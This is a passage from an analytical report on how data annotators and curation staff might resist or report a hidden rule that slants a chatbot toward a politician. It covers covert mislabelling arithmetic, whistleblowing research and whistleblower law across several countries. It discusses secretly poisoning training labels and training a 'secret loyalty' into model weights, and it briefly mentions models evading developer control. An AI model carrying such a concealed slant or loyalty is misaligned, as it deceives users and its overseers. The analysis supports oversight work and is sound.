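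Leaking takes only one person, and it can reach people with the power to demand a change. Meta said it was revising its chatbot rules after Reuters obtained them, while Apple denied that its leaked guideline showed any change of policy. The difference probably had a lot to do with the content of the documents. Almost anyone can see what is wrong with letting a chatbot have romantic conversations with children, but a reader would need a lot of context to be alarmed by a longer list of sensitive topics.

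### Covert mislabelling

A worker who is afraid to object openly might secretly give labels that break the guideline. Redundancy makes this much less effective than it seems. Suppose 10% of annotators invert every label, everyone else follows the rule, and the developer takes the majority of three independent judgements on each item. The final label changes only if at least two of the three annotators are inverting:

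3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

A tenth of the workforce changes about 2.8% of the final labels when each is decided by a majority of three judgements, and about 0.9% when it is decided by a majority of five. If the rule favours warm answers about the minister, about 97% of the final labels still favour them under a majority of three. With β at 1, as in the first training example, about 97% of the chatbot's answers about the minister would also be warm.

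The inverters would also stand out. The other two annotators would outvote an inverter on 81% of items, but someone who followed the rule on only 1%. Real data is messier because honest annotators also disagree, but vendors still look for this kind of pattern. Wang and colleagues interviewed a technical lead whose team hid test items among ordinary tasks to find struggling annotators.

Secret dissent has more effect when each item gets only one judgement, because 10% of the labels then change. The effect also grows quickly as more annotators take part. If 40% of them inverted their labels, about 35% of the results would change under a majority vote of three. But if that many were willing to take the risk, they could probably achieve more by refusing together.

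The case for covert mislabelling is that an annotator with no savings, no access to the client and no safe way to report may have no other way to resist a rule that serves a politician. Following the rule would mean contributing to the wrong. The developer is also owed the least obedience here, because it has no legitimate claim to an annotator's help in deceiving the public. On this view, even a small reduction in the slant is better than none, and mislabelling can achieve it without anyone having to believe the annotator.

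The main objection to secret mislabelling is that nobody can hold the annotator to account. Others can correct someone who asks a question or refuses openly, but a secret mislabeller acts alone and may be mistaken. If the rule about the minister was meant to correct a model's unfair harshness, an annotator who inverted the labels because they sincerely believed the rule was propaganda would help preserve a real bias.

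A developer also can't tell from the dataset whether covert mislabelling is a protest or an attack, because someone paid by the minister's opponents would submit the same labels as a conscientious objector. Tolerating one would mean tolerating the other, so even a well-run company has to treat both as sabotage.

Developers also can't easily separate dissent from carelessness. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This kind of filter might miss someone who mislabels deliberately but consistently. But the result shows that whoever decides which annotators to exclude can change the data substantially, possibly more than many people dissenting in secret could.

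Secret dissent can help hide misuse. Suppose a rule produces a 60/40 slant in a dataset with one judgement per item. If annotators secretly invert a random 10% of the labels, the slant shrinks to 58/42. By the statistical standard used earlier, an investigator would then need about 300 comparisons to detect it instead of about 190. The model would be slightly less biased, but the evidence against whoever wrote the rule would be weaker.

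Whether a label counts as dishonest depends on what the developer asked for. Coyne describes a 2022 Anthropic project in which researchers didn't select annotators for agreement and banned only a few whose data was very poor. The researchers hoped that varied judgements would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Annotators who have been asked for their own opinions can disagree with each other openly without mislabelling anything. Under a stricter guideline, they need some other way to register an objection. The DataWorks form let workers do this by choosing a "concerning" option, and the client had promised to ask why they used it.

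## Who reports wrongdoing and what happens to them

Instead of resisting a rule in secret, an annotator can report it to someone with the power to change it. Many researchers call this whistleblowing even if the report never leaves the company. The usual definition comes from *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by Janet Near and Marcia Miceli (not the Miceli who did fieldwork at annotation companies). They define whistleblowing as the disclosure of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" by present or former members of an organisation to anyone who may be able to act. They also count outsiders whose work the organisation controls, so a vendor's freelancers qualify.

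### The decision to report

Near and Miceli's model has four decisions. The observer decides whether an activity is wrong and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the person who reported it. According to *What Happens After Whistleblowing* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025), later versions of the model start with how people become aware of wrongdoing. This gives the observer roughly five steps: noticing something, judging it wrong, feeling responsible for acting, finding somewhere to report it, and weighing what they could lose against the chance of success. Annotators and curation managers are likely to get stuck at different steps.

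An annotator told to prefer favorable answers about a finance minister can easily notice the rule because it is on screen all day. If the misuse is in a filter that removes articles critical of the minister, only the curation staff can notice it.

Near and Miceli expect people to judge an activity wrong when the evidence is unambiguous and the activity conflicts with their own values or the organisation's stated ones. A manager can check who requested a filter and whether it fits company policy, but an annotator often doesn't know which company's policy applies.

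Some jobs, such as internal auditor, officially require people to report wrongdoing. Annotators and curation managers seldom have that duty, but a manager who is responsible for a dataset will probably feel they should deal with any problem in it. An annotator can reasonably think that the guideline's author should deal with it, or any of the several thousand other people who have read the guideline.

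People who don't know where to complain may never do so. Publicising a channel for complaints shows them where to go and suggests that the organisation's leaders want to hear from them. A manager can go to the legal department or a director, while a freelancer usually has a project chat run by the vendor.

A manager who reports wrongdoing risks a career, while an annotator who does so risks perhaps a few weeks of work, but the manager also has a much better chance of changing something.

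Because a report requires all five steps, their probabilities multiply. As an invented example, suppose one annotator in ten notices that the rule is odd, one in five of those thinks it is wrong, one in five of those feels responsible, one in four of those knows where to take it, and one in ten of those accepts the risk. One annotator in 10,000 then reports the rule. With 5,000 annotators acting independently, the chance of at least one report is about 39%. If all of them knew where to take a concern, the chance would be about 86%, even if their willingness to accept the risk stayed the same. Not knowing where to take a concern can therefore matter as much as fear.

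### What people predict and what they do

In 2012 Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange tested what people do when a request is plainly wrong. In what seemed to be a writing task, an experimenter asked Dutch university students to write a persuasive message recruiting others from their college for a separate study with obvious risks, which he said he meant to conceal. About 77% of the students complied fully, according to *On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017). Fewer than a tenth reported him. When the researchers described the situation to other people, most predicted that they themselves would refuse or blow the whistle.

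Bocchiaro and Zimbardo later ran a similar experiment in Palermo with 600 students, 100 in each of six conditions, but this time measured only refusal. The experimenter told students that in his previous study, 24 hours of sensory isolation had caused anxiety, depression and hallucinations, and that he had forbidden some participants to leave. He now wanted to try 72 hours. He admitted that his career mattered more to him than a person's safety, then left each student alone for two minutes to think. The students had already received €4 and knew they could keep it if they withdrew.

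| Condition | Refused |
|---|---|
| Student is alone with the experimenter | 21% |
| Student hears that the previous student refused | 26% |
| Student has just refused to give false testimony for a professor | 42% |
| Agreeing also commits the student to a series of long meetings | 59% |
| Two other students in the room refuse | 76% |
| Student only reads about the situation and predicts their own response | 86% |

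As in Milgram's experiments, seeing other people refuse made a big difference. Hearing about a refusal raised the rate by only five points, which could easily be chance. If annotation is similar, a post on a workers' forum about someone who turned down a project may do little to encourage others to refuse.

The threat of dull meetings nearly tripled the refusal rate. One student said the research was valuable but they hadn't wanted to attend. Annotators might therefore resist a biased task more if the vendor makes it tedious or badly paid than if the vendor makes it pleasant, for reasons that have little to do with the bias.

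None of the 276 students who complied resisted in secret by writing a negative message, although they were alone at the computer. This is weak evidence that annotators wouldn't do much covert mislabelling, but the students had only five minutes and strict instructions about which words to use.

Bocchiaro and Zimbardo caution that asking people what they would do may hint that something is wrong, which would inflate the 86%. Some students may also have thought they were doing the experimenter a favour. Unlike these students, annotators have weeks to think a rule over, but their guidelines are unlikely to contain a warning as blunt as this experimenter's.

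Studies of workplaces also find a gap between intention and action. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with whether people said they would report than with whether they actually had. Workplace characteristics seemed to best predict who suffered retaliation. In *Intention without action*, Oelrich (2021) complained that researchers had since made little progress on whether stated intentions predict behaviour. A developer that asked its annotators whether they would report a biased rule would therefore learn little about how many, or which ones, would do it.

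### How often employees report

Surveys that ask employees what they have already done give much higher reporting rates than the experiment. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, surveyed more than 75,000 employees in 42 countries between August 2022 and January 2023. Its headline figures are medians across the countries. About 65% of employees had observed misconduct in the previous year, according to Bizcommunity, and 72% of those observers had reported it, according to Jaeger. Of those who reported it, 46% said they had suffered retaliation (Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2023).

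Other surveys differ on the first two figures. The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024) describes a survey of over 12,000 employees in 16 countries in which only 25% had been aware of misconduct in the previous year, up from 18% in 2021. In Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which drew on 1.2 million responses from 98 companies, half of the employees who witnessed misconduct didn't report it. Question wording probably explains part of the difference, since the Ethics & Compliance Initiative asked about 26 specific kinds of misconduct. Ethisphere's companies may also be unusual, because they chose to survey their staff about ethics.

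Even a reporting rate of half is far higher than in the 2012 experiment, where a tenth or fewer reported the experimenter. But many of the reports in the surveys were probably about everyday matters that an employee could raise with a familiar manager, and people may also remember an informal complaint as a report. The surveys are better evidence that employees will mention ordinary misconduct than that they would expose a secret plan by the people in charge.

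Reporting also depends on the workplace. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024), 61% of employees who saw misconduct reported it in workplaces where staff felt least able to speak up, compared with 82% where staff felt most able. Only 8% of employees worked where staff felt most able, and almost a quarter of employees doubted that a report would stay confidential. A platform that forbids freelancers to discuss even their suspicions about the client would presumably score badly on such a survey.

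Seniority doesn't seem to make people more forthcoming. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, based on 5,464 people in 53 countries and territories, 43% of board members had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the previous two years, compared with 19% of employees. Board members may have had more concerns because they see more, and the figures don't show what share of those concerns went unreported. But about four in ten board members also said they had experienced or seen retaliation for reporting, compared with 16% of employees. A curation manager may therefore know enough to make a convincing report but also have seen a colleague face retaliation for making one.

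Edirisinghe and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of what happens to people after they report wrongdoing. The consequences included dismissal, ostracism, bullying by colleagues, anxiety, depression and strain on families. Whistleblowers tended to suffer a wider range of reprisals when the wrongdoing was serious and the wrongdoer powerful. On that evidence, reporting a chief executive for secretly slanting a chatbot would be among the riskiest kinds of reporting. Hostile supervisors and colleagues made retaliation more likely, while whistleblowers' pay, hours and length of service often made no significant difference. Twenty-six of the 34 studies included Americans, so the findings may not apply to an annotator in Nairobi.

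### Who exposed corporate fraud

Most misconduct in these surveys was probably much less serious than secretly slanting a chatbot. Large corporate frauds are a closer comparison, because powerful people organise them and work hard to hide them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each to identify who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the 152 cases that did not come out through a company's own governance, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, 7%.

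For each fraud, the researchers compared ten kinds of people who might have exposed it. Having inside information made someone 15 percentage points more likely to expose it. An employee may gain less from exposing a fraud than an investor who has bet against the company, but the employee comes across the evidence during ordinary work, while the investor has to search for it. The advantage of inside information disappeared when the researchers gave larger frauds more weight, which they took to mean that the effort of finding evidence stops mattering when the stakes are high enough.

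By this reasoning, a curation manager is the most likely person to expose a filter that protects the minister. Journalists might also spend months on the story if the beneficiary were a head of government and somebody told them where to look. Dyck and colleagues couldn't rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some of the journalists in their sample, so 17% may understate what insiders contributed.

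Money also influenced whether people reported fraud. A US law lets people who reveal fraud against the government keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer et al., 2024) also lists financial incentives among the factors that increase reporting. Someone who exposes a slanted chatbot can seldom hope for such a reward.

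More than a third of the employees who exposed frauds concealed their identity. Among those whose names came out, 82% alleged that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave such employees in 2002 changed how many frauds they exposed. The percentages are rough because they come from only 27 cases of employee whistleblowing. They may also understate the usual harm to whistleblowers, because people who expected the worst presumably kept quiet and never entered the sample.

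### Evidence, status and the hope of being heard

*Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985), a survey of nearly 8,600 employees at 15 organisations, found that people who had observed wrongdoing were more likely to report it if they had convincing evidence and the wrongdoing was serious. An employee who discovers fraud may have false accounts as evidence, but an annotator typically has one line of a guideline. The line about the minister proves that the rule exists, but not who asked for it or whether anyone was deceived, and by itself it doesn't look very serious.

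Colleagues can also discourage people from reporting by dismissing their concerns, according to The Psychologist's summary of a 2012 study by Marcia Miceli, Near and others. An annotator who asks about the rule in the project chat and is told that it is just a style preference will probably drop the matter. The colleague may well believe this, having seen the same fragment.

A whistleblower's status affects whether anyone listens. Half of the financial analysts who exposed frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample were on a magazine's list of the best in their field, compared with about 10% of the other analysts covering the same companies. The researchers suggest that a warning may be credible only when it comes from someone with an established reputation. A freelancer whom nobody at the developer has met has no such reputation, but this matters less if the freelancer can supply the guideline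 itself, because readers can then judge the text without trusting the leaker.

People also want to know that a report will achieve something. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 government survey of American federal employees. About 80% named effectiveness as one of the two most important considerations in deciding whether to report, and about 40% named protection from retaliation. In other surveys, people who had complained were more willing to do so again if they thought managers' attitudes had changed, while retaliation made no clear difference. Near and Miceli therefore suspect that someone who thinks a report is pointless never weighs the risks. If so, promising annotators that nobody will punish them would achieve little while their questions go unanswered.

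### Contractors with less to lose

The large surveys covered employees, so they are a poor guide to freelancers and temporary staff. Data workers have talked to journalists, as the reports on Outlier and Project Lily show, but mostly about pay, privacy and working conditions. Near and Miceli's theory gives some reasons to expect more reporting from outsiders and other reasons to expect less.

Whistleblowers are expected to depend less on their employer than other people do, because they are younger, less ambitious for promotion or able to find work elsewhere. Many freelancers fit this description. They have no promotion to lose and no office where colleagues could shun them, and the project may end in a month anyway. A lawyer who grades answers through Mercor could lose the account and still practise law.

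However, an organisation is also more likely to punish someone it doesn't need. A vendor with hundreds of thousands of freelancers can replace almost any of them. It can stop offering an annotator tasks instead of dismissing them, which looks the same to the annotator as a quiet month. Workers with weak ties to a company may still need the income, since most data workers in the Communications Workers of America survey had money worries.

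Even a freelancer with little to lose may have too little hope of success to bother. Near and Miceli borrow from a theory of motivation in which people weigh each outcome by how likely they think it is. In a simple version, someone reports misuse if

sB > rC

where s is the chance that the report stops the misuse, B is how much stopping it is worth to them, r is the chance of retaliation and C is what retaliation would cost. Suppose an annotator has a 20% chance of losing two months' pay and a 1% chance of success, while a manager has a 50% chance of losing two years' pay and a 30% chance of success. Each will report only if stopping the misuse is worth more to them than 40 months of their own pay. The annotator's poor chance of being heard cancels out the advantage of having less to lose. If that chance rose to 5%, the annotator's threshold would fall to eight months' pay.

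An annotator might have a better chance of getting a result by going to a journalist than to the vendor. Near and Miceli predict that people will go outside an organisation when they don't know how to complain internally, fear the consequences or expect no result. All of these reasons could apply to a freelancer on a code-named project. If a company gives its annotators no way to contact it, it may therefore first learn of a bad rule from a newspaper.

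The vendor could pass the concern on to the developer, with more evidence and standing than any single annotator has. But a vendor that accused its own client of misuse would be in a similar position to an auditor who exposes a client's fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within the year or shortly afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came to light some other way. A vendor that relies on a few large clients could lose far more money by accusing one of them than by ignoring one annotator.

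## Which reports the law protects

A law can make reporting less risky by forbidding a company to punish the person who reports, or by making the company pay if it does. A report covered by such a law is called a protected disclosure. A report qualifies only if the law covers the worker, treats the conduct as a reportable wrong and allows the report to go where the worker sent it. If the worker signed a confidentiality agreement, the law must also override it.

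In a hypothetical case, an annotator in Nairobi works for a subcontractor, and a new line in the guideline requires annotators to prefer the warmer answer about another country's finance minister. The developer is in California, offers its chatbot in the European Union and has told nobody outside the company about the rule. The annotator has managed to identify the developer. The table shows how the main American and European rules would treat a report about the rule in cases like this.

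| Rule | Covers a vendor's annotator? | When is a secret slant reportable? | Who may receive the report? | Overrides confidentiality agreements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, in ordinary cases | If it breaches the developer's safety framework | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain colleagues | Yes, for covered employees |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees only | If it seems to break a law | Public bodies, superiors | Yes |
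| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Yes | If it breaks federal law or endangers public safety, health or national security | Federal agencies, Congress, the worker's own employer | Contracts can't waive its protection |
| US securities rule 21F-17 | Yes | If it involves a possible securities violation | Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes |
| EU Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | Yes | If it breaches the AI Act or certain other EU laws | Employers, authorities and sometimes the public | Yes, if the disclosure is necessary |

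### California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its whistleblower rules protect a "covered employee", which the law defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). One such incident would be a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone.

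An annotator who grades tone isn't responsible for that risk, and neither are most curation staff. Freelancers aren't employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that early drafts of the bill counted contractors and unpaid advisers, but late amendments narrowed eligibility. The definition doesn't specify whose employee the person must be, so a safety tester on a vendor's payroll might try to claim the status.

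The law also limits which dangers are reportable. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading control. A chatbot that treats a finance minister too favorably does not meet these conditions.

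Covered employees can also report a breach of the act itself, which gives them a better chance. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification, including by insiders. Training a secret loyalty into a model changes its weights, so if an engineer did this without approval, a colleague on the safety team could probably report a failure to follow the framework. It would be harder to report a chief executive who ordered the same training, because the company could say the modification was authorized.

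SB 53 strongly protects the few people it covers. Developers may not use contracts to stop them from making protected reports. The largest developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on any investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter. A director or officer accused in a report doesn't receive it. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights.

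SB 53 also deals with the difficulty of proving why someone lost a job. An employee has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies this, and an outsider has no way to tell who is right.

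Other employees in California have to rely on section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this section covers every industry and protects employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation of the law to a government agency or to someone with authority over them. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation. An xAI tutor employed in California could use this law if they had reason to think a guideline was illegal. New York's equivalent goes further, because it covers some independent contractors and protects reports of a serious danger to public health or safety even if no law has been broken.

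Neither California law would protect the annotator in Nairobi, who is employed by a Kenyan subcontractor and does not work on catastrophic risks.

### Federal law in the United States

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though this put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection because the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal.

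Senators from both parties introduced a bill in May 2025 that would fill part of this gap. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover current and former independent contractors as well as employees, and it counts subcontractors as employers. It would protect reports of any breach of federal law connected with developing or using AI. It would also protect reports of a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if no one had broken a law.

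A secret slant in a chatbot that millions of Americans use might qualify as a danger to national security if a foreign government had arranged it. The argument would be weaker if the slant benefited an American company, and weaker still if it benefited a politician whom the developer's chief executive liked.

The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies and Congress. It would also protect internal reports, but only those made to a supervisor or someone with authority at the worker's own employer, which for a subcontracted annotator is the subcontractor. The bill therefore might not protect an annotator who emails the developer to ask whether the rule is genuine, even though that would be the most sensible first step. The bill also defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it doesn't clearly stop a developer from asking a subcontractor to remove an annotator,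 though the subcontractor could still be liable for removing them.

No contract could waive these protections, and a company couldn't force a worker into arbitration first. But AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to explicitly ban agreements that discourage reporting and to protect people who go public after other routes fail. Without those additions, a company could keep using such agreements until someone challenged them, and an annotator who sent the guideline to a newspaper would have no protection under the bill.

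The remedies suit well-paid staff better than annotators. A worker who won would get double back pay and legal costs. For someone earning $200,000 a year who was out of work for six months, double back pay would be $200,000. For a full-time annotator on $2 an hour, it would be about $4,160 over the same period, which is hardly worth a long dispute with a large company.

The bill had not become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it in August 2026. That June, two of its sponsors had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as extending protection to contractors, but the original bill already included them. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Even if Congress passed the 2025 text, it would probably not help the annotator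 in Nairobi, because it doesn't mention work abroad and American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress says otherwise.

An existing Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, Rule 21F-17, forbids hindering anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule isn't limited to employees or to companies listed on a stock exchange. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up their right to whistleblower awards. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the agency to investigate OpenAI's agreements on similar grounds. OpenAI said its policies protected the right to make protected disclosures.

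People outside the United States can report to the SEC and collect awards, but only for reporting securities violations. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the award is between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The smallest award on a fully paid penalty of just over $1 million would be about $100,000, or 24 years' full-time pay at $2 an hour. The rule about the minister might involve a securities violation if the developer had assured investors that its chatbot was politically neutral while taking money to favour somebody.

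The SEC rule wouldn't get the annotator's job back. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act forbids retaliation against employees who report securities fraud at listed companies, and in 2014 the Supreme Court extended this protection to employees of those companies' contractors. But federal appeals courts have refused to apply it to people working abroad. The annotator could therefore report to the SEC in spite of the confidentiality agreement but, if the subcontractor found out, could still lose the job and have no remedy in an American court.

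### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive comes closest to fitting the way data work is organised. It protects employees and the self-employed, and it expressly includes people who work under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. They can report through an internal channel or go straight to a public authority. They can also go public if an authority fails to act in time, or if they have good reason to believe the public interest is in imminent danger.

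Under the directive, people can't be held liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach, and they can't waive this protection. They are protected even if they were wrong about the facts, as long as they had reasonable grounds to think the information was true and within the directive's scope.

The directive covers reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, including consumer protection, product safety and data protection. Article 87 of the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems and models, adds the Act to that list. The European AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. In a statement quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, the Commission warned users that the law would not yet protect them from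 retaliation for breaking a confidentiality agreement. It said that the directive would cover reports of breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026.

The tool is for people "professionally connected" to the developers that the AI Office supervises, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors among the intended users, along with employees, shareholders and members of management bodies. Users can upload documents, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The tool accepts reports in any official EU language, including English, so the annotator in Nairobi could probably use it as it is. A separate tool handles complaints about suspected breaches of the act. National authorities also have responsibilities under the act, so the right channel depends on who is reporting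 and which obligation is involved (CADE, *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*).

The AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, but only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Warm answers about a finance minister might influence a few votes without meeting that standard, and the Act has no article against secretly favouring a politician.

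The act's documentation rules may be more useful. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office that describes how they obtained and selected their training data, the main design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. A developer that deliberately trained a chatbot to favour the minister would have to record this or leave the documentation incomplete. If the developer omitted it, a curation manager who had seen both the documentation and the guideline could make a fairly strong report. The annotator has seen only the guideline and would be guessing what the developer had told the AI Office.

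The AI Act applies to a Californian developer that offers its model in the EU, and the directive's list of protected people doesn't require them to live there. But the protection would be hard to enforce abroad. A court in Berlin or Dublin could act against a company within its reach, but it could hardly make a Kenyan subcontractor take the annotator back. A Kenyan court hearing a claim under the confidentiality agreement wouldn't have to follow the directive. The annotator's best protection in Europe would therefore be the tool's anonymity.

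### Kenya, India and the Philippines

As of 2025, Kenya had no general whistleblower law, although lawmakers had drafted several bills. Its Employment Act makes it unfair to dismiss an employee for bringing a complaint against the employer, unless the complaint is irresponsible and unfounded. This helps annotators on employment contracts but not freelancers. The provision also fits a complaint about unpaid wages better than a report that a foreign developer is misleading its users.

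Two narrower Kenyan laws might also apply. The Bribery Act protects people who report bribes, so it could cover the annotator if a manager at the subcontractor had taken money to insert the rule about the minister. The Access to Information Act protects people from suffering at work, or under a contract, for disclosing confidential information in the public interest. This seems broad enough to cover an annotator, and it would be the best argument in Kenya against the confidentiality agreement. But the act is mainly about access to records held by public bodies, and its examples of the public interest centre on lawbreaking, corruption and abuse of office, so relying on it to leak a commercial guideline would be risky.

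Kenyan courts may be more willing to hear a case against the developer than its contracts suggest. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators who had worked for Meta through an outsourcing company could sue Meta in Kenya over their dismissal and working conditions. A dismissed whistleblower could use the same reasoning to sue the developer there, but would still have to show that the dismissal broke a law.

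India passed a Whistle Blowers Protection Act in 2014, but the government had still not brought it into force more than ten years later. It covers wrongdoing by public servants, so it would have little to do with a private vendor. The more relevant law is the Companies Act, which requires listed companies, and some others that hold public deposits or large bank loans, to give directors and employees a way to report "genuine concerns" and to protect those who use it. Unlike most of these laws, it doesn't require the concern to be about something illegal. An employee of a listed outsourcing company in India could therefore report a strange rule internally, but a freelancer on a platform could not count on the same protection.

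The Philippines also lacked a general whistleblower law as of 2025, despite repeated attempts to pass one. Its witness protection programme is for people who testify about serious crimes. Going public carries an extra risk there because online libel is a crime and truth isn't automatically a defence. An annotator who accused a named politician of buying favourable answers could face prosecution, even if the guideline they cited was authentic.

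### When a hidden slant breaks no law

Most of these laws protect reports of illegal conduct or serious physical danger, and secretly slanting a model may be neither. This is the most serious of the Nairobi annotator's legal problems, and a salaried curation manager in San Francisco would share it. No general American law requires a chatbot to be politically balanced. In 2024 the US Supreme Court said that a government can't interfere with a private company's selection of speech just to achieve a better balance. That case was about social media feeds. A developer would certainly claim the same freedom for chatbots, but courts have yet to settle how far it extends to them.

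A manager who reported the rule about the minister could therefore report every fact correctly and still not have made a protected disclosure. The company could admit that it had favoured the minister, deny that this was illegal, and dismiss the manager for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

A law can forbid a company to lie about AI or political bias without mentioning either. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. If a company made a promise like OpenAI's about ChatGPT's objectivity and secretly broke it, an employee in California would have reasonable grounds to report deception under section 1102.5. Under the proposed federal act, the same report would count as reporting a breach of federal law. In Europe, a misleading claim of neutrality could violate consumer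 law, which the Whistleblower Directive covers.

This argument depends on what the company has promised. A developer that promises nothing is harder to accuse of deception than one with a detailed behaviour document, so the more open company takes on more legal risk. A regulator would also have to show that users cared about the promise, and that should be easier to show for political neutrality than for a slightly warmer tone.

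Reports about models sold to the US government may also be protected. A July 2025 executive order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Under the order, developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgements into a model unless users ask for them or can readily find out about them. A developer that certified its model met these terms while hiding a slant might be defrauding the government. The False Claims Act rewards people for exposing such fraud and forbids retaliation against contractors and agents as well as employees.

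That might be the strongest American protection for a vendor's annotator, but it only works if the government buys the slanted model and is willing to pursue the case or let the whistleblower do so. An administration that benefited from the slant might not agree that it was partisan.

Election law applies to fewer cases. If a company slanted its chatbot by arrangement with a candidate for federal office, the help could count as an illegal corporate contribution. A developer that tried to influence American opinion at the request of a foreign government might have to register as that government's agent. Both arguments require evidence of who asked for the rule, which an annotator almost never has. The Federal Election Commission has also been reluctant to second-guess technical decisions. In 2023 it dismissed a Republican complaint that Gmail's spam filter was a contribution to Democrats,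 because it accepted that Google had commercial reasons for the filter.

Product liability law helps least. The EU's new rules treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, but they cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data. A user who was led to think too highly of a minister could not claim for any of these.

Consumer and procurement law narrow the gap in protection, mainly for people who can compare a hidden rule with a public promise or a government contract. Most whistleblower laws require a reasonable belief rather than proof, so a manager with the relevant documents wouldn't need to win the legal argument to be protected. An annotator has only one line of a guideline and would have to work out which of a dozen laws it might break, and in which country, before deciding whether it was safe to speak.

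### Channels that companies offer

A company can accept reports even when no law requires it to. SB 53 pushes developers to set up internal reporting channels, but only for covered employees. Contractors' options depend largely on how a company words its own code of conduct.

Google expects temporary staff, vendors and independent contractors to follow its published code of conduct. The code bans retaliation against "any worker here at Google" who reports a possible violation of the code, company policy or the law. A report of an unapproved change to a guideline could therefore be covered even if the change was legal. But Google has said that the people who rate Gemini work for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, so it is unclear whether they count as workers "at Google".

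Microsoft's supplier code gives suppliers' workers a way to contact the company directly and says Microsoft won't tolerate retaliation against anyone who reports a concern in good faith. That is closer to what an annotator needs, but a supplier code mainly sets standards for the supplier. It works well if a vendor's manager has tampered with a guideline, because Microsoft would want to know. If the questionable rule came from the developer, the supplier would only have followed its client's instructions, and the report would go to the company that wrote the rule.

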